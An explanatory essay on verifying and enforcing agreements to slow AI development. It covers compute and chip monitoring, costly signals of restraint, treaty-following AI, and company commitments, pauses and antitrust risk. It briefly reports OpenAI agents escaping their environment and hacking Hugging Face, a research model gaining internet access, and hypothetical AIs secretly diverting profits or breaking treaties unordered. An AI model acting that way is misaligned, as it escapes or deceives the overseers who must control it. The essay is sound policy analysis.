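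In their model, one side can try to arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt costs something and may or may not succeed, and the watching side has some chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- *Transparency*: the chance of getting caught must be high enough to make cheating unattractive.
- *Security*: inspections must not reveal so much that the watching side would rather use the information to attack or build up its own arms.

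The example above can show how these requirements interact. Without a deal, A can expect only the 2.4 it would get from war. A deal can give it as much as 4.4, since B needs 5.6, and arming successfully would give it 6.4. Suppose that each attempt costs A 0.1. If an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success in each period, B needs at least a 35 per cent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, B needs an 89 per cent chance. Above about 53 per cent, even certain detection would not be enough, because A would too often have finished by the time B found out. (Coe and Vaynman avoid this last problem by assuming that B can react quickly.)

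Faster arming also makes inspections harder to tolerate. When A's attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time, the deal can survive if information from inspections raises B's chance of winning a war from 70 to as much as 81 per cent. Above that limit, no division of the prize would keep both sides in the deal. When attempts succeed half the time, the limit falls to 71 per cent, and B has to see almost everything while learning almost nothing that would help it in a war.

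Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Washington took this as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Saddam Hussein was hiding his own security arrangements. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also protected him personally. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Debs and Monteiro had treated American uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as unavoidable. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have removed it if Saddam had been able to let them in safely.

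Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections, partly because France would have learned how little Britain had ready for France's defense.

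In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check an arms agreement without exposing too many military secrets. They wanted to ban a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They later suggested giving inspectors access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

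The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. Some earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because the rival won't accept the inspections the hawks demand.

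Rivals can easily spot a large data center, but checking how it is used is harder, because chips that serve customers could quickly be switched to training a forbidden model.

### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that two features make a technology hard to control. One is that its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. The other is that it is built into many parts of the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals much else. AI has both features, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

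Some people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Vaynman and Volpe think this would fail because inspecting a country's most capable AI models might expose algorithms and training data that both its companies and its armed forces depend on. A visit to a nuclear power plant, by contrast, reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

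One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and make decisions in a way people can audit. Governments could make these standards a condition of buying AI or supplying it to allies. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

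The cartel might make an arms race in drones or missiles easier to track, but it would not slow the development of AI itself. A company could build superintelligence in a civilian data center without breaking any of the cartel's rules. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could work only if a lead gained in secret would be short and cheating would bring a limited advantage. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive would deny that the advantage from cheating is limited.

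A slowdown could avoid part of the dead zone by limiting all large training runs, whoever ordered them. Inspectors would then have to measure how much computing a project used, but would not have to determine whether its purpose was military. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the interwar period could similarly have made limits on armies easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, at enormous cost to the civilian economy. Limiting only the largest AI projects would cost much less, but would still delay civilian benefits.

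Checks can also produce false alarms when permitted and forbidden work look alike. In their model, Coe and Vaynman assume that checks can miss cheating but never produce false alarms, though they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. If an honest country had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, it would have a 70 per cent chance of at least one within five years.

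### Counting chips and finding data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of checking an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They ask which task would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

They expect monitoring to keep working, because inspectors can watch each chip individually and, as a last resort, cut a site's power. Tracking new chips is feasible for now because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Three companies make the fast memory the chips use. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

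Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Better algorithms could make a forbidden project harder to find as well as faster. If the project needs 100,000 H100s today and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year, then after a little over two years it would fit in a building that satellites might miss.

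The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Even so, 1 per cent of the 4.5 million chips not traced to an owner would be 45,000, enough for several sites close to the smallest size that satellites can find. If governments tracked all new chips, this hidden stock could not grow, and the main search would take place when countries joined the agreement.

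Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming chips and other consumer hardware. They also consider only what is technically possible, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. So neither answers Coe and Vaynman's objection that a government might refuse the inspections because of what they would reveal.

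### Checking a computation without seeing it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could not verify rules about what data centers compute if they signed an agreement today, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training that developers can spread over many small sites.

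Their plan relies on cryptographic commitments, short codes that work like a fingerprint of a piece of data. A commitment reveals nothing about the data, but it can later prove that nobody has changed it. A check would work as follows:

1. While A trains a model, hardware in its data center records commitments to the code and data.
2. A later brings the code and data to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together.
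3. The commitments show whether A has brought the real material.
4. A program that both countries have inspected checks the material against the agreed rules, and B sees only the result.

B can keep its test questions secret as well, so A cannot train a model just to pass them. Like the missile sensor of the 1980s, the system would check one thing and reveal as little else as possible. If the system is secure, it weakens the argument that AI inspections must expose a country's algorithms and data.

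Parts of the system already exist. Some leading chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that at least one of them cannot see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated this. Harack thinks the security is probably good enough for commercial models but is not confident it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break in. A system secure enough for state secrets would take a few more years of work.

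The choice of hardware affects how soon an agreement could start. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design and install devices outside the chips, for example in network equipment, within several months. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to spread. A rival also could not fully examine a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. The table compares these methods with the others that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

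| Method | What it could detect | When | What it would reveal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centers | Once cooling equipment is visible | Little beyond location and size | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Chip tracking | New chips that never reach a monitored site | When a shipment goes astray | How many chips each country has, and where | A full record of existing chips |
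| Devices outside the chip | Forbidden work at known sites | During the work | Little, if the design is sound | Devices tested and installed at scale |
| New mechanisms inside the chip | Forbidden work at known sites | During the work | Little, if nobody has tampered with the chip | Years of design and replacement |
| Checks in a neutral data center | False reports about past work | After the work | Only whether it followed the rules | The data center and security strong enough for state secrets |
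| Human inspectors | Forbidden work and undeclared equipment | During a visit | Possibly military and commercial secrets | Agreement on where they may go |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and warns that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. A country that wanted to cheat would use a hidden data center rather than one full of sensors, and the quickest of these devices could detect nothing there.

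### Research that needs only a few chips

A limit on computing power would not stop people from finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check a ban on such research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful.

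People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to the most advanced AI, and suggests interviewing them and rewarding those who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families might encourage people to report their own government's secret projects. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these at any site in a member country, though no member has ever requested one.

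A ban would also discourage unmonitored research, since most companies and scientists obey the law. Scher guesses that work on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If secret progress slowed to a tenth of its speed, the monthly shift in the detection example would be 0.003, and B would have almost seven years to notice instead of eight months. But a ban would not deter researchers whose own government had ordered them to break it.

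AI systems that do research could undo much of this advantage. They are easy to copy, they don't need to recruit colleagues who might talk, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Governments could monitor them much more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal objections, but only where they knew the systems were running.

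## Could the leader credibly promise not to use its advantage?

If rivals never agree on a limit, or cannot verify compliance with one, one state may pull far ahead. The other could accept this if it trusted the leader not to abuse its position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could earn that trust. By restraint they mean a policy of not threatening another country's survival, even if AI made that easy. They argue that governments should weigh this policy against other ways to avoid a preventive war, but do not claim that it is the best one.

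Some Americans might object to making concessions to adversaries, but Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, because even a war it won would do the country great harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Another objection is that companies build advanced AI, not the government. But the government already buys AI from them for military use, and rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its victories as a sign of American state power.

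### Why a rival might not believe the promise

The power shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made it much stronger and richer. Powell's example illustrates this with a state, A, whose chance of winning a war against B rises from 0.3 to 0.8. A can keep B from attacking by giving it the whole prize in the first period and promising it 0.52 of the prize in every later one. Once strong, A would get 0.48 per period by keeping the promise but could get 0.64 by fighting. Breaking the promise would gain A 0.16 per period, or 1.6 over the whole future, so B can trust A if A would lose more than that by cheating.

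Now suppose that AI makes the prize ten times as large and the promised shares stay the same. A would gain 16 by cheating, but everything the two sides have to divide today is worth only 10. A could not set aside a large enough penalty from today's wealth to cancel that gain.

The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change. A new president may want different things, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Nobody has ever held so much power, so an official's record is a poor guide to how they would use it, and rivals may assume the worst.

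### What the promise has to cost

Patell and Guest's appendix turns the problem into a game between A, which is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and B, which fears it:

1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. B knows only how likely each is.
2. A sends a signal by accepting a cost, m.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c.
4. If B has not attacked, A gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate B. Domination is worth V<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It costs B V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c.

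Suppose peace is worth 0 to each side and war is worth −10. Domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and −100 to B. If A has promised restraint and would lose 40 by breaking the promise, an aggressive A still gains 10 by dominating B. It keeps the promise only if it would lose at least 50 by breaking it. In general, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if m ≥ V<sub>D</sub>, where m is the state's loss from breaking the promise and V<sub>D</sub> is the value it places on domination.

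A promise that meets this condition works even if B never learns whether A is aggressive or restrained. Both kinds of A will make the promise, since refusing would lead to war, and neither would gain by breaking it. An aggressive A would refuse only if it preferred fighting now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that B would catch up. In the example, it would refuse only if it stood to lose at least 10 by holding back and at least 60 by breaking the promise.

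The appendix also gives a limit on how much risk of a type shift B can tolerate. B holds back if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no more than c/V<sub>B</sub>, which is 10 per cent here. Patell and Guest apply this limit to a promise that already meets the condition above. But such a promise would restrain A even after it turned aggressive, so the shift should make no difference. The limit matters when later leaders might value domination more than what they would lose by breaking the promise.

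### Four ways to pay for credibility

Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Quek. The table shows what an aggressive A would do in the example if each signal cost it 55.

| Signal | When A pays | A's payoff if it dominates B | A's payoff if it holds back | What an aggressive A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | −5 | 0 | Holds back |
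| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | −5 | −55 | Dominates B |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | −5 | −55 | Dominates B |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | −5 | 0 | Holds back |

The United States could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. A president who broke the vow would risk losing support at home and trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if they benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since a country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this penalty alone would make the promise credible.

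Congress could make using force politically riskier for presidents by requiring them to consult it first, but the wording of the requirement would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and would probably last more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end much sooner. Covert attacks are even harder for Congress to oversee, because the law lets presidents delay reporting them or tell only a few congressional leaders.

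Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an attack. It escapes the war and gets to dominate its rival later, so in the example it would pay up to 60 for peace, while a restrained state would pay only 10. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore deter the restrained one too. One such signal would be funding research to make AI systems follow their model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want them to behave. The research might seem reassuring if these documents required respect for sovereignty, but governments and developers want AI that follows its specification anyway.

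Paying those researchers year after year would be an installment cost. An aggressive government could keep paying until it was strong enough to dominate its rivals, because the payments would not make domination less attractive.

A reducible cost gives a state a material reason to keep its word. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party that would return them only if the country kept its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. The right amount is also hard to set, since a sum that would be painful to lose now may be trivial later. They suggest using prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make more abundant. Finally, a dominant state might take the assets back by force.

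AI chips might avoid the first difficulty. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and continue using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. To prevent this, the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. However, losing these chips would be a smaller penalty if the United States built many more at home.

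### Taking away the option of domination

The harm a leader would suffer for breaking its promise may never outweigh what it would gain by dominating the world. A foreclosure guarantee would instead make domination impossible, or nearly so. For example, a developer might build AI that could not design superweapons or mount devastating cyberattacks, or AI that had these abilities but refused to use them against other states, whoever gave the order.

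Nobody can yet reliably keep dangerous skills out of an AI or make it refuse to use them. Such skills may appear as AI becomes more capable in general, and users have often got around models' refusals. An AI that never worked on a weapon could still make discoveries that people turned into one. It could also help build a successor that would work on weapons. Patell and Guest consider AI that would refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee. But if its makers had given it the wrong goals, they might be unable to correct them, and the same technique could lock in malicious principles.

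The leader could also build guarantees into its weapons. An *active shield*, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorized use, but these restrain individuals, not the armed forces as a whole. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody could remove their constraints. They would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though their owner might fake one to unlock them and an enemy might hide one to keep them locked. A missile that switched itself off over a particular country would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location.

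*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike without waiting for anyone to decide. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar but slower mechanism. If a member complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch that needed no vote would be harder to stop, but an enemy could cripple the United States by faking evidence of a strike.

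Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and are not sure it should.

### How much reassurance is enough?

These drastic measures matter most if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wants to use it. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to destroy another country's sovereignty.

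In the example, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 per cent. Suppose it puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that A would then gain it at 60 per cent, and the chance that A would abuse it at 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent chance of domination, so B attacks. If A can lower only B's estimate of the chance of abuse, to 30 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 9 per cent and B does not attack.

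Fairly ordinary measures might make the promise credible. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and write that principle into the specifications of its AI systems. Regular diplomacy would give rivals fresh evidence of American leaders' aims. The promise need not last forever if B expects to catch up. But some signals could backfire. For example, special rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming.

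Better lie detectors might also help leaders prove that their promises are sincere. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026) predicts that reliable ones would make treaties more robust, though they could also make authoritarian governments more stable. A lie detector would not solve the type shift problem, because an honest leader can still change their mind later or lose an election.

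How much reassurance B needs also depends on how it could stop A. If B would lose 50 instead of 10 by going to war, it would tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance of domination. If it could stop A by sabotage and lose only 1, it would do so whenever the chance of domination was above 1 per cent. Promises that prevent a war may therefore do little to prevent sabotage.

### Relying less on promises

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium that depends less on trust. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with what the leader does after it succeeds. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it does not seem intent on subjugating others. But the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the strategy has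 three other elements:

- intelligence on the other side's progress, and on accidents and misuse of AI
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience against attacks and accidents, which Mazarr considers most important

Resilience would include dispersing and protecting data centers, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to cope when essential systems fail. Mazarr compares it to the assured ability to retaliate that kept the nuclear peace during the Cold War. A country that can survive an attack and strike back doesn't need to trust its rival as much.

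The strategy depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country can gain total dominance. Mazarr thinks the more pressing dangers are terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen and AI systems that cause harm on their own. Washington and Beijing both have reason to prevent these, so they have grounds to cooperate.

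If progress is that gradual, leaders have less need for elaborate guarantees. The plan is much weaker if progress is sudden, because a country that falls behind can't catch up by investing more. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change how both sides behave. Staying even could also keep a race going.

### Could AI itself make a promise binding?

AI could partly make up for the lack of an authority above states if it carried out an agreement even after its owner wanted to back out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that secure hardware and contracts written as software already let people delegate some conditional commitments to machines without a central authority.

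Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that would obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. A state whose armed forces and civil service relied on such agents would find the treaty hard to break. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make a promise to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable. Using such agents might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

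Without such constraints, AI could make treaties less credible than they are now. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or talk to the press, but AI agents loyal only to their government would be much less likely to do so. They might even break a treaty without orders because doing so helped their side, and a rival could not tell whether they had been ordered to.

Companies could also struggle to make credible promises. In an example from O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* (2022), two AI developers agree to share their profits so that neither has to rush. One then builds an AI that secretly earns money and sends it to the company's shareholders, where the other developer cannot reach it. O'Keefe suggests that both companies use only AI that follows the law and let a neutral inspector check it. In a dispute between them, neither could use AI that the other lacked, in case one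 had built an AI that could win any legal case.

The post *Freeing Thucydides* goes further, suggesting that AI could be the enforcer that rival states have always lacked. The two sides might train it together, or hold its weights jointly, and give it control of weapons so that it could punish cheating. One side could secretly sabotage the training, but the post argues that the deal only has to be better than the alternative. It also warns that such a settlement would favor whoever was powerful at the time and might make bad aims permanent.

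In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests a public agreement to punish anyone who breaks a deal on AI, with a penalty larger than their gain. If someone broke the deal to build superintelligence, the agreement would specify how that superintelligence should respond. This would meet the condition m ≥ V<sub>D</sub> only if the superintelligence cared about the agreement, and a government that cheated to build it would have a strong reason to train it not to.

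*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that if a commitment depends on how an AI agent behaves, the user may be able to escape it by shutting the agent down. A treaty-following AI that refused to help with an attack would stop the attack only if its government had no other way to carry it out.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments could also help with extortion and brinkmanship. An article in War on the Rocks describes the economist Thomas Schelling's "little black box", a device that would retaliate automatically and so make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat is easier to make credible than a promise of restraint, because a state needs only one machine that will carry out the threat but must show that it has no machine that could break the promise.

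Before relying on such a promise, a rival would have to verify that:

1. The AI really has the constraint, and clever instructions cannot get around it.
2. The AI in use is the one that inspectors examined. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.
3. Its successors will keep the constraint.
4. The leader has no other AI or weapons that would let it dominate without the constrained AI's help.

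The last condition is probably the hardest to check. The rival would have to search for hidden data centers, as it would to verify a limit on development, and also track the leader's weapons.

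## What have rival companies and governments agreed so far?

By December 2026, neither companies nor governments had announced a binding limit on how fast they would develop AI. This was true even though two American companies should find a commitment problem easier to solve than states do, because they can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it.

Each explanation for this failure predicts different behavior. Rivals with a commitment problem will offer to slow down if the others verifiably do the same. Rivals who lack information will misjudge each other's strength and ask for too much. Rivals who think the prize can't be divided will argue about who gets it. A side that prefers to race will refuse even a deal it could check and enforce.

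### Promises that companies made alone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was promising to concede if it fell behind, as the loser must if a race with a single winner is to be settled by agreement. The promise would have applied near the end of the race, when the company that was behind had the most reason to cut corners.

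OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival was careful enough and how close it was to success. The trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, was also ambiguous in a close race because two companies could both meet it.

OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival seems to have lapsed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that OpenAI expects to sometimes work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not mention stepping aside or say whether the charter still applies. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

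Anthropic dropped a different promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and recommendations it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

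The new policy does contain promises that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
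- If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

A player in a trust game would offer the second promise, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 33 per cent. In a close race with even one careless company, none of the three promises requires a delay.

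Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It promises regular risk reports with outside review, which could help competitors judge its conduct. But it can rewrite the policy, and had issued three further versions by the end of May.

Breaking a promise of this kind mainly damages a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. A bad reputation can make it harder to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in a practice when they heard they were losing candidates over it. This pressure may be enough to get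 companies to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but a company that slowed down for long could lose far more than a few recruits.

OpenAI paused some development on its own twice within two months, although Anthropic's reasoning suggests that a company can hardly risk stopping alone. In August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its most advanced development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access in September.

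OpenAI paused for safety reasons, without making the decision conditional on what competitors did, so these pauses were not bargains. They show that a company may stop alone when its own systems alarm it and the pause is short. An eleven-day pause gives up little of a lead, so it is weak evidence that a company would stop alone for a year.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers blamed "intense competitive pressure" for making it hard for any company to slow down alone.

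On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

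Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The second step has a legal problem, so Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June, Nicholas Felstead (2026) thinks a court might treat a joint pause this way, because it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

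Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help the companies in an antitrust case. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no dealings with them.

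The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but no company can be sure that the others will stop. If they sign a formal agreement, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

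Competitors need clear terms, ways of checking and penalties for cheating before they can believe each other's promises. If the competitors are companies, these same features would help prove in court that they had made an illegal agreement. Governments face no court that would fine them for making an agreement, which reverses the advantage that companies should have over them.

In the racing model, legal liability is an extra cost of making a deal. The bargaining range in the first worked case was 0.30 wide. If each side expected legal costs of 0.05, the range would shrink to 0.20, and if each expected 0.15, it would disappear.

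On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They cited as evidence Amodei's essay, the supportive replies that Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis published the same day, and the July statement. Huamani (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down. Their lawyer argued that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies would be dangerous.

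If the companies did make an agreement, it was weak, because public statements of support give no company a way to punish another that speeds up. The lawsuit could still discourage a stronger agreement. Felstead points out that companies may avoid cooperating just to escape years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

Amodei's waiver would solve only part of this. Permission to discuss safety does not necessarily include permission to limit output, and Felstead notes that federal decisions about whom to prosecute do not bind state attorneys general. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gathered antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could learn from such guidance which kinds of cooperation the government considers acceptable, but subscribers could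 still sue. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but thinks this solution is the least likely to come soon.

Antitrust law does not explain everything the companies have failed to do. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before giving the public more confidence. Each company could lawfully admit evaluators or publish the conditions under which it would stop.

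### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company at the White House, and they signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord also mentions future laws or regulations, so companies that ignored it might face stricter rules later.

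In Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead and police themselves. The weakness of that arrangement was already visible on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside evaluators could make such warnings harder to ignore, but only if they had enough access and could publish their findings.

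The accord is evidence about why companies have not agreed to slow down. With the president as host, they had a good opportunity to ask for legal protection and jointly promise a slower pace, but they promised safety controls instead. Trump had already rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so the companies had little reason to expect help with a slowdown. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

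### What governments have promised

The White House reported in November 2024 that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily inspect the other's launch procedures, so neither could be sure of detecting a violation. The promise is still fairly believable because each country has reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, whatever the other does.

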